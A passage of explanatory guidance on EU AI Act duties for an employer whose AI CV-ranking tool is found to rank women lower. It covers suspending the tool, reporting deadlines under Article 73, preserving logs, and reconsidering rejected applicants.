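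| Stop | The tool may be violating people's rights, or staff can't identify the affected cases | The tool stays off, and no rejection goes out, until the responsible manager accepts the repair |

Under Article 26(5), an employer that has reason to think the tool endangers fundamental rights must suspend it, so restricting it is not always enough. Restricting the tool is fairly safe if it can't read two-column CVs, but would be hard to defend if it ranks women lower.

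Suppose the software company updates the ranking tool on 1 March 2028. On Monday 6 March, a check shows that women's share of the top 1,000 has fallen from 47% to 31%, although half the applicants are still women. The responsible manager turns the tool off, holds back the rejection letters and informs the software company and the authority. On Wednesday, staff test the tool by scoring each of 200 CVs twice, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The woman's version ranks lower in 140 of the 200 pairs.

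The employer now has good evidence of a serious incident. Under the Commission's draft, the employer has 24 hours to tell the company, and if the company doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the employer must report the incident itself. If the 15 days run from when the employer discovered the incident, the report is due by 23 March.

Under Article 73(6), until the company informs the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, even to repair the model. Under the draft, these alterations include software updates, changed settings and edited log files. Both organisations should therefore save the model, its settings and the logs before making any repairs.

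The employer must also reconsider anyone it rejected between the update and Monday. Because it recorded which version ranked each CV, recruiters can find these applicants, read their files without seeing the score and invite those who should have had an interview.
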